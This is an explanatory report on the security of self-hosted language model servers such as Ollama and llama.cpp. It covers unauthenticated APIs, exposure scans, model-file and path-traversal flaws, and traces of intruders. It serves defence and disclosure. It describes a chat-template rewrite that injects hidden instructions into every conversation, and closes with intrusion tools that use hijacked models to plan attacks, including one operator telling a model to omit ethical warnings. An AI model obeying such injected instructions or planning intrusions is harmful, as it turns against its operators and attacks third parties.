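# Security of locally hosted language model servers: open APIs, model-file flaws and memory leaks

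## How a local model server works and what it is trusted to protect

A model server is a program that loads a language model and answers requests for text over a network interface. Commercial chatbots send each prompt to a model server run by a provider such as OpenAI or Google, which computes the reply. Running a model server at home or in an office has also become easy, because many developers now publish the weights of their models (the numbers a model learns in training) for anyone to download, as with DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K3. Running such a model on one's own hardware is called local hosting, or self-hosting.

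People run models locally mainly to protect their data. Tokarev and Itach (2026), who work for the security company Cyera, give the usual reasons in *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* as privacy, cost control, and rules that forbid sending data to third parties. Their examples include a trading firm that must keep its strategy out of other companies' logs and a defence contractor that may not send classified material off its premises. Local hosting also appeals because the operator picks the model and no provider can alter or withdraw it. Open WebUI's *FAQ*, the help page of a popular chat interface, lists submarines and polar research stations among the sites where a cloud service cannot be used.

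Hosting a model locally determines where the computation happens, but who can access the data depends on the software between the user and the weights, and there is a good deal of it. The appeal of self-hosting is often stated more strongly, as in the listing for one popular model server, Umbrel App Store's *Ollama*, which says that self-hosting "ensures full control over your data".

### The programs and how they nest

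*Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) divides LLM deployment software into four layers: inference engines, which do the model's arithmetic; serving frameworks, which receive and route requests; user interfaces; and developer tools such as programming notebooks. Products can span more than one layer. For example, llama.cpp is an inference engine written in C and C++, but it also includes a server, llama-server.

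| Program | What it does | What it contains or calls |
|---|---|---|
| Open WebUI | Chat interface in the browser, with user accounts | Calls Ollama, or any server that imitates OpenAI's request format |
| Ollama | Model server that also downloads and manages models | Contains llama.cpp, and a second engine, MLX, mainly for Apple's chips |
| llama-server | The model server that comes with llama.cpp | Contains llama.cpp |
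| vLLM | Engine and server for many simultaneous users | Has its own engine |
| SGLang | Engine and server for the same kind of work | Has its own engine |
| NVIDIA Triton | General server for machine-learning models | Loads engines as plug-ins, vLLM among them |

The nesting can go several levels deep. Open WebUI offers a container image (a program packaged with everything it needs to run) that includes Ollama, which in turn includes llama.cpp. Ollama 0.30 runs models in GGUF, llama.cpp's file format, through llama.cpp itself (Ollama, *Improved performance and model support with GGUF*, 2026). Model Runner, a server from the container company Docker, can hold llama.cpp, vLLM, SGLang and MLX side by side (Docker, *Inference engines*). The desktop programs LM Studio, Jan and GPT4All also build on llama.cpp.

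A flaw in llama.cpp can also affect products that include its code, such as Ollama. Ollama users may be running llama.cpp without knowing it, and they get a fix only after Ollama's developers adopt the new version and the users install it. Releasebot's *Ollama Release Notes* (2026) lists one such update in the November 2026 release. Tokarev and Itach call llama.cpp the engine behind the majority of local deployments. Their evidence is the list of products that use it and its more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, which suggest wide use but do not measure it. Each product uses different parts of the engine, so not every flaw affects every product.

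### One request, from the browser to the weights

Suppose a lawyer types a question about a contract into Open WebUI. The browser sends the question, the earlier conversation, the name of the chosen model and a few settings to Open WebUI's own server. According to the blog post *What Open WebUI is actually doing when you click send* (2026), that server checks the lawyer's login, looks up the stored configuration for the model and builds a new request for the model server. If the lawyer has uploaded the contract, Open WebUI has already split it into overlapping pieces, typically 512 to 1,024 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and stored them in a database. It now picks the pieces closest to the question and adds them to the message.

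The new request goes to Ollama over unencrypted HTTP, by default to an address on the same machine, according to a tutorial by the hosting company centron. The browser never contacts Ollama directly. Open WebUI's troubleshooting guide describes this as a security benefit, because a user has to log in to Open WebUI before anything reaches the model server. This is true as long as Ollama can be reached only through Open WebUI.

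Ollama then loads the model's weights into memory if they aren't already there. By default, it unloads a model after five minutes without use, so it has to read the file from disk again for the next request. The file can be large. In an example from Ollama's documentation, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 takes up 42 GB. A GGUF file starts with a description of its contents, including the size and shape of each tensor (a multi-dimensional array of numbers that holds weights). The engine uses this description to work out how much memory to set aside.

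Next, a chat template, a small text program that often ships inside the model file, puts the conversation into the model's input format. The engine converts the text into tokens and runs them through the model's layers to compute a probability for every possible next token. It draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Each new token passes back through Ollama and Open WebUI to the lawyer's screen as it is generated. The engine keeps its intermediate results in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to process the same text twice. According to llama.cpp's README, llama-server sets aside up to 8,192 MiB for its prompt cache unless the operator changes the limit.

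By the time the lawyer reads the answer, parts of the contract have passed through the browser, Open WebUI's database and the model server's memory. The model retains nothing between requests, so Open WebUI sends the whole conversation each time. A single intercepted request can therefore expose everything the lawyer has typed in that chat.

### Addresses, memory and severity scores

A program accepts network connections at a port, a number that distinguishes it from other programs on the machine. Ollama's port is 11434. The program's bind address, the network address on which it listens, determines which machines can connect. Only programs on the same machine can reach 127.0.0.1, the loopback address. The address 0.0.0.0 stands for all of the machine's network interfaces, so a server that listens there accepts connections from any computer able to send it traffic. Changing one setting, OLLAMA_HOST,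 moves Ollama from loopback to 0.0.0.0. centron's *Expose Ollama on the Network* (2026) says the change "turns an unauthenticated local API into an unauthenticated network API". An API is the set of operations that a program offers to other programs. llama-server can require a key from its callers, but only if the operator sets one.

According to the projects' documentation, both servers listen on the loopback address 127.0.0.1 by default, Ollama on port 11434 and llama.cpp's llama-server on port 8080. This contradicts Hou and colleagues, who write that Ollama exposes its API publicly by default. Tokarev and Itach write that llama-server typically listens on 0.0.0.0.

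Containers probably explain much of the gap. Inside a container, 127.0.0.1 means the container itself, so a server that listens only on that address can't be reached from outside the container. The README's sample command for running llama-server in Docker therefore sets the address to 0.0.0.0. Open WebUI's help page recommends the same address for services on the host machine that a container needs to reach, and warns of the security implications. An operator can therefore configure a server to listen beyond loopback just by following the instructions.

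Each operation in an API has its own address, or endpoint. For example, Ollama's /api/tags lists the installed models, and Open WebUI calls it to fill its menu. Hou and colleagues collected 158 endpoints from the documentation of 15 programs and sorted them by function. Only 23 generate text or chat. Another 28 load, list, inspect or delete models, and 19 handle files, so a caller who reaches a model server may be able to do much more than chat.

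A running program takes blocks of memory from a pool called the heap and returns them when it has finished with them. Languages such as Go and Python return memory automatically. In C and C++, the programmer usually has to write code to return it, and llama.cpp's core allocates and frees much of its memory manually. Ollama's main program is written in Go, but Ollama's *Development* guide describes native code that developers must build alongside it, so Go's safeguards do not cover the whole product.

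One of the flaws that Tokarev and Itach found involves a llama-server option, off by default, that unloads the model after a period without requests. The server could free the heap block that held the model's vocabulary just before another part of the program read from it. Using memory after freeing it is called a use-after-free, and an attacker who manages to refill the block before the read controls what the program reads. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-43631 in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. On the 0-to-10 CVSS severity scale, it scores 9.2 ("critical") under version 4.0 and 8.1 ("high") under version 3.1, so CVSS scores are hard to compare without their version numbers.

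### Five assumptions behind "local is safe"

The belief that a local model is safe because it runs locally combines several independent claims.

1. Prompts stay on the machine. Ollama's developers write that they "don't see your prompts or data when you run locally". The same program also offers cloud models, which do send prompts to the company, and a setting that switches the cloud features off.
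2. Outsiders cannot reach the server. On a single computer this rests on the loopback address. Where a whole office shares the server, it rests on a firewall or a private network.
3. Everyone inside is trustworthy. A model server that demands no password treats any person or program able to connect as an authorised user.
4. A model file is inert data. Weights are numbers, and on this view opening a downloaded model is more like opening a photograph than installing a program.
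5. The server holds nothing else worth stealing. Whether that is so depends on the installation. Open WebUI, for one, can store user accounts, uploaded documents, API keys for outside services and access tokens for connected tools.

llama.cpp's maintainers, a team of volunteers, leave much of the work of making these claims true to the operator. Under llama.cpp's *Security Policy*, operators should run untrusted models only in a sandbox, an environment that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. They should not use llama-server at all if they must expose the machine to an untrusted network. Those who run several models in shared memory are responsible for keeping the models out of each other's data. The maintainers do not count the risks on this list as vulnerabilities in llama.cpp. For a volunteer project that is an understandable place to draw the line, but it leaves the second,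 third and fourth assumptions in the hands of whoever typed the installation command.

### Where an attacker starts

An attacker needs a way to get data into the server to do any harm. On the open network, an address and a port are enough. If the server responds, the attacker can call its endpoints like any other client, without knowing who owns the machine or what it is for.

Other attackers begin inside the network. A guest on the office wi-fi, a dishonest colleague or an infected laptop is already behind the firewall, and a malicious program on the server itself can also connect over loopback. The user's browser runs on the user's machine, so it can connect to a model server there at 127.0.0.1, and a hostile web page can try to make it send requests to that server. Browsers and servers restrict this by checking a page's origin, the site it came from. By default, Ollama permits only the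 origins 127.0.0.1 and 0.0.0.0, but users can add others, including those of browser extensions.

An attacker can also target a server without connecting to it, by publishing a model file under an attractive name and waiting for somebody to load it. Neither a firewall nor a loopback address prevents this, and the file can reach a machine with no internet connection on a disk that an employee carries in, as legitimate models do. Tokarev and Itach covered both routes when they chose where to look for flaws in llama.cpp. They examined how it handles web requests and reads GGUF metadata, as well as the link between the engine and Android apps. The two routes can be combined, since an attacker who reaches an endpoint that loads models may also be able to choose the file.

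## What a model server lets an anonymous caller do

An anonymous caller is anyone who connects to a server's port without an account or password. Ollama, llama-server, vLLM and NVIDIA Triton all accept requests from anonymous callers by default. The table lists the defaults given in each project's documentation for running the program outside a container.

| Server | Listens on | Login | Encryption | Do using a model and administering the server share a port? |
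|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | 127.0.0.1, port 11434 | None, and no setting that adds one | None | Yes |
| llama-server | 127.0.0.1, port 8080 | Off; optional API key | Off; optional | Yes |
| vLLM | All interfaces, port 8000 | Off; optional API key | Off; optional | Yes |
| NVIDIA Triton | All interfaces, port 8000 for HTTP and 8001 for gRPC, a second request protocol | Off; optional secret header for chosen operations | Off; optional for gRPC | Yes, but Triton refuses requests to load or unload models unless the operator allows them |

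The four servers differ mainly in which network addresses they listen on. This is probably because people often run Ollama and llama-server on their own computers, while vLLM and Triton usually serve other machines in a data centre.

The last column matters because a simple firewall filters traffic by port. If chat and model deletion use the same port, the operator can't open it for chat alone. Triton partly separates the two by default, loading its models once at start-up and accepting no changes afterwards. Ollama accepts both chat and deletion requests from any caller.

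### How a loopback server ends up on the network

Tokarev and Itach describe loopback servers as listening on all interfaces, probably because of containers. *Ollama Model Registry Path Traversal RCE* (Tzadik and Lobstein, 2026) reports that Ollama's default Docker image listens on all interfaces (0.0.0.0) and runs as root, the account with full control of a system.

Inside a container, listening on 0.0.0.0 opens the server only to the container's own network. The operator uses a Docker option to make the port available on the host machine. If the option lists only port numbers, as it usually does, Docker opens the port on every interface of the host. An operator who wants to limit access to loopback has to put 127.0.0.1 before the port numbers. Somebody who runs a typical installation command can therefore expose Ollama to the office network without changing Ollama's settings.

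Outside a container, one setting is enough to open an Ollama server to the network, and it is easy to change by accident. Ollama's FAQ gives general instructions for setting environment variables, the named values that configure a program. Its example for both macOS and Linux sets OLLAMA_HOST to 0.0.0.0:11434, so a reader who copies it to get the syntax right also exposes the server.

A server whose bind address is 127.0.0.1 can also be open to the whole internet. The same FAQ has instructions for using Ollama with ngrok and Cloudflare Tunnel, services that carry traffic from a public address to a port on a private machine, and with Nginx, a web server that can forward requests. Ollama still listens on 127.0.0.1 in all these set-ups because the forwarding program runs on the same machine. The sample Nginx configuration doesn't require a password. An operator who checks only Ollama's bind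 address would wrongly conclude that nobody outside can reach it.

### What an API key covers

llama-server and vLLM can each require an API key, a secret string that the client sends with its requests. llama-server checks the key on nearly all its endpoints but leaves a few open, including the health check and the list of models.

vLLM's key covers much less. The server checks it only on endpoints whose path begins with /v1, which are the ones that imitate OpenAI's API. vLLM's security guide warns that the same port carries other sensitive endpoints with no check at all. One of them, /invocations, exists for compatibility with Amazon's SageMaker service and runs the model just as the protected endpoints do. The guide also lists endpoints that pause and resume text generation. A caller without the key can therefore still use the model, unless something in front of vLLM blocks those paths.

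Ollama does not protect its own API with a key. Client programs written for OpenAI's API usually require one, so users following Ollama's documentation enter a dummy value, which the server ignores. A user who has entered a key could reasonably believe that the server checks it.

### Ollama's operations, one at a time

Ollama gives every caller the same access as the server's owner. Its API has eight main operations for working with models: list, show, generate, pull, create, copy, delete and push.

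The List operation returns the name, size and modification date of each installed model. This reveals little if the model is public, but if a company built the model itself, the name alone may reveal what the company is working on.

The show operation returns a model's configuration, including its chat template, settings and system prompt (the instructions the model receives before each conversation). If the operator has put internal rules or a password in the system prompt, any caller can read them.

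The generate endpoint runs a model on the caller's text using the operator's resources. A caller can also use it to block or delay other users. According to Ollama's FAQ, the server queues up to 512 requests by default and rejects any more with an error, so a caller who keeps the queue full blocks everyone else. Each request can also set how long the model stays in memory, overriding the operator's setting. A negative number keeps the model loaded indefinitely. Zero unloads it immediately, so the next user has to wait for it to load. If the operator has signed the server in to ollama.com, an anonymous caller can also use Ollama's cloud models through generate, and those requests count against the operator's account.

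Pull downloads a model from a registry, an online store of model files. The caller picks the model and can name a registry other than Ollama's own. A few requests can fill a disk, since a model like the Llama 3 version mentioned earlier takes up 42 GB. Ollama keeps no list of approved registries and checks no signatures, according to a third-party report in the vulnerability database of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. Ollama does compare each downloaded file with its digest, a fingerprint computed from the file's contents. This shows whether the download is intact, but the digest comes from the same registry as the file, so a hostile registry can supply a harmful file with a matching digest.

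The create call builds a model from an existing one or from a file, using whatever template and system prompt the caller supplies. The new model can replace an installed one of the same name. *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Exposes Ollama to Persistent Attack* (Cross, 2026) describes an attack, found by Oasis Security, that uses create to rewrite a model's chat template. The attacker's instructions then enter every later conversation but aren't visible to the agent software that calls the model. The attack doesn't require a bug in create, which works as designed. Create can also convert a model's numbers to a smaller format, and a flaw in that conversion leaked the server's memory.

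The copy operation stores an installed model under a second name. According to the report that CIRCL hosts, it overwrites existing models without requiring authorisation, so a caller could replace a model that an office uses every day with a different one under the same name.

The delete call removes a model from the server. The operator can download a public model again, which takes time, but a model that a company has fine-tuned (trained further on its own data) is lost unless somebody kept a backup.

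The push operation uploads a model to a registry. For a company with a fine-tuned model, this may do the most damage, because it copies the weights outside the company. Elastic's *Ollama API Accessed from External Network*, which describes an alert in Elastic's security software, lists model theft among the consequences of exposure. Pushing to ollama.com requires a key pair that identifies the server, but the server uses its own key pair for whoever makes the request, so an anonymous caller needs no credentials.

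None of the eight is meant to return another user's prompts or run a program on the machine. A caller usually needs a flaw in one of them to do either.

### Path traversal in 2024

A registry delivers a model as a manifest, which lists the model's parts, followed by the parts themselves. The manifest identifies each part by a 64-character digest, and Ollama uses the digest to name the file it saves the part in. This is safe only if Ollama first checks that the value it received is a digest.

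Before version 0.1.34, Ollama did not check the digests it received from a model registry, according to OSV's *CVE-2024-37032* (2024), an entry in an open database of software flaws. A hostile registry could send a file path containing "../", which means "the folder above", in place of a digest. Ollama then saved that part of the model outside its model folder, where the attacker chose. Security researchers call this a path traversal.

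A file written to the wrong place becomes dangerous when another program loads or runs it. SentinelOne's *CVE-2024-37032*, a security vendor's account of the flaw, lists configuration files, scheduled jobs and executable programs among the things an attacker could overwrite to run code. Attackers could also use the flaw to read sensitive files, according to the same account. The server ran as root in the Docker image, so ordinary file permissions offered little protection.

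The flaw scores 8.8 under CVSS 3.1, on the assumption that an attacker needs low-level privileges, but it is unclear what those would be on a server without accounts. If the attacker needs no privileges, the score would be 9.8.

In version 0.1.33, a caller could also use pull to delete arbitrary files, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-44779* (2025). Ollama's developers fixed that flaw in 0.1.34 as well, although GitLab's entry dates only from August 2025. Push had a milder flaw that revealed which files existed on the server until 0.1.46, according to OSV's *CVE-2024-39722* (2024).

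Ollama versions before 0.1.34 are very old by now, but attacking them has become easier. In February 2026 Tzadik and Lobstein published a ready-made attack for CVE-2024-37032 in Metasploit, a free toolkit that security testers use to break into systems with the owner's permission. Criminals can download it too, and they can use it against anyone still running one of these versions on an open port without understanding the flaw.

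### How a registry could steal a token

CVE-2025-51471 concerns Ollama's credentials. Some registries require proof of identity before they provide a model, and they answer the first request with the address of a login service. Ollama contacts that address, proves its identity with its private key and receives a temporary token for the download.

Ollama 0.6.7 didn't check that a login address belonged to the registry that supplied it, so a hostile registry could name a server of its own and collect what Ollama sent there. The CVE record lists the consequences as stolen authentication tokens and bypassed access controls. The harm depends on the account. According to Ollama's FAQ, the server's key pair lets it push models to ollama.com, pull its owner's private models and run cloud models. The private key stays on the server, so the thief gets less than full control of the account. Ollama's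 developers fixed the flaw by making the program reject a login address on a different host from the registry.

The severity ratings in *CGA-96qx-pp2v-q7hm*, an advisory from the container-image supplier Chainguard, give a CVSS score of 6.9 (medium). The score is not higher partly because someone has to start a pull from the hostile registry. On a personal computer this is a real obstacle, because the attacker has to persuade the owner to do it, but on an open Ollama server the attacker can call pull directly.

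### The same mistakes in newer code

By 2026 Ollama had two pieces of code for downloading models, the original and a newer one for models stored as individual tensors. The newer code did not always include fixes made to the original.

*CVE-2026-85180 lets Ollama model pulls reach internal hosts* traces one such case through the source code. When Ollama requests a file from a registry, the registry may reply with a redirect, which tells Ollama to fetch the file from another address. A hostile registry can redirect Ollama to an address on the operator's private network, which the attacker can't reach from outside. On a rented cloud machine, one such address belongs to the metadata service, where the machine may obtain its own credentials. After an earlier flaw, CVE-2026-5530, Ollama's developers had made the original downloader check where redirects lead. The tensor downloader handled redirects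 with its own code, which didn't check their destination until version 0.34.2.

The person who reported the flaw got an Ollama container to send repeated requests to an internal machine, which proves that an outsider can make the server contact a private address. The test didn't show that the outsider can read the reply. The damage depends on which internal services act on such a request.

In April 2026 OSV's *CVE-2026-7020* (2026) recorded another path traversal flaw, in the digestToPath function of the tensor downloader, affecting Ollama versions up to 0.20.2. It scored 2.9 (low) under CVSS 4.0 because the attack seemed difficult and the effect on confidentiality small.

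CVE-2026-103663 involves a function of the same name and has much more serious consequences. *Exploited vulnerability* (Torres, 2026) reproduces the description. The function did not check digests properly, so a remote caller without a login could use pull to write a file outside the model folder. In most Ollama Docker images, the server can write to the folder that holds its own program files. If the attacker's file lands there, Ollama loads it at the next restart and runs it as root. This is close to what happened in 2024, apart from the wait for a restart, and the cause is again a digest that Ollama did not check properly.

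The fix is in version 0.35.0. Ollama had reached version 0.40.13 by 29 October 2026, according to Releasebot, so anyone who has installed a current version since then has the fix.

There is less evidence that attackers have used the flaw. VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks on known flaws, added CVE-2026-103663 to its list of exploited flaws on 9 December 2026, citing public reports. On that day, Torres had not confirmed the attacks, and the flaw was in neither of the two official catalogues Torres checks, which are run by the US agency CISA and the EU agency ENISA. This evidence is enough reason to update at once, but it does not show how many servers, if any, have been broken into.

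### The argument over logins

Leaving out a login is easiest to justify on a personal computer. According to Ollama's documentation, access from the same machine needs no authentication. Programs on such a computer mostly run under the owner's account and can often read the model files directly, so a password would protect little. Every chat interface and code editor that connects to Ollama would also have to store the password, probably somewhere a malicious program could find it.

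NVIDIA has a different reason. Its secure deployment guide describes Triton as one component of a larger system, where a gateway in front of the server handles authorisation and encryption. A company that already runs such a gateway has little use for another set of passwords in each component. As the previous section described, llama.cpp's maintainers leave network protection to the operator.

The objection is that these reasons depend on conditions the servers don't enforce. In *Bleeding Llama*, threatroad says an Ollama server that others can reach is like "an unauthenticated admin panel". For example, Open WebUI's login doesn't protect a law firm's Ollama server if every laptop in the building can reach port 11434 directly. The report hosted by CIRCL goes further and calls the open operations a design flaw.

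Requiring a login greatly reduces the number of people on an office network or the internet who can make the server pull a model from a hostile registry. It would not have fixed any of the flaws above, though, and a logged-in user who pulled such a model would still have handed over a token.

The objection is convincing only for servers that listen beyond loopback, which suggests treating them differently from those that don't. Since version 3.2, Redis, a widely used database, has rejected connections from outside callers if the operator leaves it open to the network with default settings and no password. A model server could likewise work without a key on loopback and require one everywhere else. Containers would still be a problem, because legitimate requests to a container also arrive from outside its loopback address. Redis's official container image turns the protection off for that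 reason.

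## How many servers are exposed and what intruders do with them

Since April 2025, researchers have published counts of Ollama servers on the open internet that range from 1,139 to about 300,000. The real number can't have varied that much. The counts differ largely because the researchers used different methods, counted different things and watched for different lengths of time.

### How a scan finds a server

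Shodan, Censys and FOFA are search engines for machines on the internet. Their scanners try to connect to ports on a huge number of addresses and store the replies, which researchers call banners. An Ollama server is easy to recognise because it replies "Ollama is running". Anyone can search the stored banners, so a researcher can count servers without contacting any of them.

Hou and colleagues searched FOFA on 20 April 2025 for 15 products, which they recognised by port, page title and similar features. Cisco's *Detecting Exposed LLM Servers* describes a similar Shodan search from September 2025. The security blogger insecurestack reran Cisco's query in April 2026 and reported the results in *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*.

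Other groups contacted the servers directly. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) counts servers that answered the company's scanner without a login. Cornelißen's *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026) reports that the security company Rapid7 read the model lists of open Ollama servers on 10 November 2026. For *Silent Brothers*, Censys and SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, scanned for 293 days and added each new host (a machine at an internet address) to a running total. Cyera's May 2026 advisory on a memory leak in Ollama gives the highest figure.

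| Source | Date | Method | What the number counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | 20 April 2025 | FOFA search | Services that match any of 15 products | 320,102 |
| Hou and colleagues | 20 April 2025 | FOFA search | Services that match Ollama | 155,423 |
| SentinelLABS and Censys | 293 days in 2025 | Repeated scans | All Ollama hosts seen at least once | 175,108 |
| Cisco | September 2025 | Shodan search | Ollama matches | 1,139 |
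| LeakIX | February 2026 | Own scanner | Ollama servers open without a login | 12,269 |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | Shodan search | Ollama matches | Over 25,000 |
| Cyera | May 2026 | None given with the figure | "Internet-facing instances" of Ollama | About 300,000 |
| Rapid7, in Cornelißen | 10 November 2026 | One-day scan that read model lists | Open Ollama servers | 7,675 |

### Running totals and snapshots

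SentinelLABS counted 175,108 hosts, regardless of how long each was online. The scans detected 36% of them exactly once. About 23,000 hosts, or 13%, appeared more than 100 times each and produced nearly 76% of the 7.23 million observations.

The total probably also counts some machines more than once. SentinelLABS places 56% of the hosts on the networks of telecom companies, including home internet providers. These providers often change a customer's IP address, and a computer that reappears at a new address looks like a new host.

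The same data contains 7.23 million observations over 293 days, or about 24,700 a day. The persistent hosts average about 240 observations each, so the scanners apparently recorded a continuously online host slightly less than once a day. If the other hosts were recorded at the same rate while online, roughly 25,000 Ollama hosts were reachable on a typical day, a seventh of the running total. insecurestack's Shodan count is similar.

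LeakIX and Rapid7 found fewer servers, perhaps partly because of the ports they scanned. Censys' *Ollama Drama* reports 10,600 "high-confidence" Ollama servers, with over a quarter on ports other than the default, 11434. A scan of only the default port misses those. Decoys may also explain some of the difference. Security companies put fake Ollama servers online to attract attackers, and a careless scan counts them as real. According to Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate*, Rapid7 warned that exposure statistics should leave out probable decoys.

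Snapshots from different scanners can't show a trend. The number of open servers seems to fall by 37% between LeakIX's count in February 2026 and Rapid7's in November, but to rise 22-fold between Cisco's Shodan search and insecurestack's seven months later. insecurestack accepts that Shodan has become better at recognising Ollama but argues that this can't explain the whole increase. That is probably right, but nobody can say how much of the increase is due to better recognition.

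Repeated measurements by one company are a better guide to growth. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Censys found exposed AI infrastructure of all kinds grew by 63% in nine months, while the exposure of industrial control systems grew by 4% over the same period.

The ranking of countries varies by scan. LeakIX ranked the United States first with 1,829 servers and Germany fourth with 1,364, while Rapid7 ranked Germany first with 1,306. The German figures are high partly because large hosting companies such as Hetzner and Contabo operate there. insecurestack blames such companies for using tutorials and one-click templates to promote rented machines for self-hosted models while saying little about security.

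### Banner matches and servers that answer

A banner match doesn't prove that a stranger can use the server, so Hou and colleagues took a sample of the matches for 13 of their 15 products and called each product's documented endpoints without logging in. The sample was large enough for a margin of error of five percentage points at 95% confidence.

For Ollama, 309 of the 384 sampled servers (80.47%) responded, compared with 36 of 353 llama.cpp matches and 10 of 362 vLLM matches. Open WebUI had the second-lowest rate of the larger groups, with 2 of 381, which suggests that its login keeps strangers out. vLLM requires no key by default, so its low rate needs another explanation. Hou and colleagues searched for "vLLM" in page titles, which may also find web pages about vLLM.

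Applying each product's rate to its number of matches gives about 133,000 services that would have answered, of which 94% are Ollama. This is less than half of the headline figure of 320,102. That figure also includes software that has little to do with language models, such as 24,531 Jupyter programming notebooks. It counts services rather than machines, and in one case 6,206 services shared two IP addresses.

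If 80% of the 155,423 matches answered, about 125,000 Ollama servers were open in April 2025. SentinelLABS and Censys were scanning in the same period, and their data suggests about 25,000 were open on a typical day. FOFA may list many fake or duplicate servers, or Censys may discard many real ones that it can't identify with confidence. Neither study shows which explanation is right. The lower figure is easier to believe because the LeakIX, Rapid7 and later Shodan counts are all closer to it.

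Cyera's figure of 300,000 exposed servers is higher than the number of hosts that SentinelLABS and Censys saw in 293 days. Cyera gives no method or counting period, so nobody can check the figure, and it is a poor basis for estimating how many servers are open today.

In a September 2026 count of AI software more generally, Mysterium VPN researchers found 36,769 exposed endpoints, only 2% of which had an HTTP login in front (Paganini, 2026, *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*). Some of the other 98% may still require a login, because programs such as Open WebUI have their own login pages.

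None of these counts shows what share of all installations is exposed. LeakIX mentions millions of Ollama downloads, but nobody knows how many became working installations. If one million did, 25,000 open servers would be 2.5% of them. Most people who run Ollama have probably not put it on the internet. Scans also miss servers on private networks, which attackers can reach by other routes.

### Why so few servers gave their version

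The Ollama request for the model list worked on 289 of the 384 sampled servers, or 75.26% (another passage of the paper gives 70.57%), but the request for the program's version worked on only 9, or 2.34%. This difference is odd because both requests only read information, neither requires a model name, and both should work on a normal Ollama server.

The pull endpoint responded on 66.67% of the servers and push on 54.17%, while show, which only displays a model's configuration, responded on 9.38%. Hou and colleagues suggest that operators had hardened their servers, but this pattern is nearly the opposite of what hardening would produce. Ollama has no switch for turning off individual endpoints, so an operator would have to filter requests with another program, and would surely block the most dangerous operations first.

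A mistake in the test is more likely. Hou and colleagues looked for the list of loaded models at /api/running, and again 9 servers answered. Ollama's endpoint for this is /api/ps, which insecurestack used. An ordinary Ollama server has nothing at /api/running, so the 9 that answered may be decoys or other programs that reply to any request. If the version request was also wrong, the same 9 servers would have answered it and the rest would have returned errors. The endpoints that need a model's name, such as show and copy, may have low rates because the test named models the servers didn't have.

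LeakIX's scan also suggests that most servers reveal their version. It found that roughly 1,000 of 12,269 servers still had the 2024 path traversal flaw. If only 2.34% of servers had revealed their version, LeakIX would have learned fewer than 300 versions. Unless LeakIX detected the flaw some other way, an attacker can probably identify open servers that run old software by querying them.

### Traces of strangers

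Rapid7's scan is the best evidence of what has happened on real servers. A model that a stranger pulls or creates appears in the server's model list. Rapid7 found signs of strangers on 4,209 of the 7,675 servers in its scan, or 54.8%. Cornelißen lists these signs, and one server can show several of them.

| Entry in the model list | Servers |
|---|---|
| A marker such as "zzvitals-beacon" or "verif_sys", sometimes with the server's own IP address in the name | 3,091 |
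| A model from a bare IP address and port | 1,817 |
| A model from a free tunnel or a throwaway registry | 1,721 |
| A model named gpt-4o, gpt-4 or claude-3-opus | 1,190 |
| An encoded file path | 55 |

The markers are useful to an attacker because, when an Ollama server pulls a model from the attacker's address, the attacker learns that the server accepts commands and can connect to outside machines. Some of the markers dated from June and were still there in November, so for five months the owners had either not looked at their model lists or not understood them.

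The commercial names are weaker evidence. Ollama can't run GPT-4o, so these entries are presumably small models under a false name. A stranger might rename a model to deceive somebody, but an owner might also rename one because some client programs work only with certain model names.

The 55 servers with file paths are the most worrying. The paths pointed to password files, environment variables and Amazon cloud settings. On ten servers, they pointed to Ollama's private key. The technique resembles the path traversal of 2024. Rapid7 didn't know which Ollama versions the servers ran and found no proof that anyone had obtained the files.

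The 54.8% figure could be too low, because an intruder who only generates text leaves nothing in the model list, and one who creates a model can delete it afterwards. It could also be too high, because some of the servers may be decoys and some markers may come from researchers testing what open servers allow. The figure doesn't measure the number of intruders, since a single automated scanner could have left the same marker on thousands of servers.

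About 79% of the servers listed at least one of Ollama's cloud models, which a stranger can use on the owner's account if the server is signed in. Rapid7 sent nothing to the models, so it couldn't tell how many servers were signed in. It also found that 28% of the servers had embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for document search. Rapid7 suspects that many of the servers belong to systems that search internal documents.

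Actual use is hard to measure from outside. insecurestack queried 254 servers in the EU and found a model loaded in memory on 8 to 12% of them at any one time. Ollama normally unloads a model after five idle minutes, so somebody, either the owner or a stranger, had probably used the servers with a loaded model shortly before.

### Attack tools that think on other people's servers

Using someone else's model without permission is called LLMjacking. The security company Sysdig coined the word in May 2024 to describe criminals stealing cloud passwords and running up bills for commercial models. In Sysdig's worst-case estimate, the victim would pay $46,000 a day. The owner of an open Ollama server usually pays for electricity or machine rental rather than for each request, and so may notice only slower answers.

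*LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes a more ambitious use of an open Ollama server, which Sysdig caught in June 2026. An intruder's program for breaking into computers used the server's model to make its decisions. The program first collected a description of a service on the target machine and sent it to the model to identify the software. The model then picked out known flaws that might apply and proposed an attack. The program carried out the attack and sent back the result, and the model chose the next step. A separate part of the program checked whether each attack had worked, so that the model's mistakes would not count as successes.

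Sysdig could read all of this because the program had to send its full instructions with every request. During the first session, which lasted about eight and a half hours, the intruder added stages and rewrote existing ones. The program reconnected two days later with all the additions. It requested seven models by name, including three commercial ones that Ollama doesn't have. Its author had probably built it for a paid service and redirected it to a free server.

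Every target was on a private network, and the attacked applications were practice programs or appeared to belong to a training site for security testers. Clark says the intruder's intention is unclear and the tool may have a legitimate use. The case therefore shows theft of computing power and an attack tool in development, but no break-in at a victim's company.

Zenity Labs, the research team of another security company, reported three similar operators from March to May 2026. All three connected to decoys.

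The first operator sent a decoy Ollama server a 140,000-character prompt containing the instructions for Strix, a program that autonomously tests systems for weaknesses. The target was a French auction site. The operator repeatedly told the model to try again, which suggests that a person was watching. Zenity blocked the attack before it could run.

The second operator used HexStrike AI, which lets a model control more than 150 security tools. This operator checked which models the decoy offered, then sent the tool descriptions but named no target. The third connected to a decoy of LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to various model providers. The decoy accepted a placeholder key. The operator told the model to help analyse how websites work and to omit ethical warnings, but then sent only test messages such as "hello".

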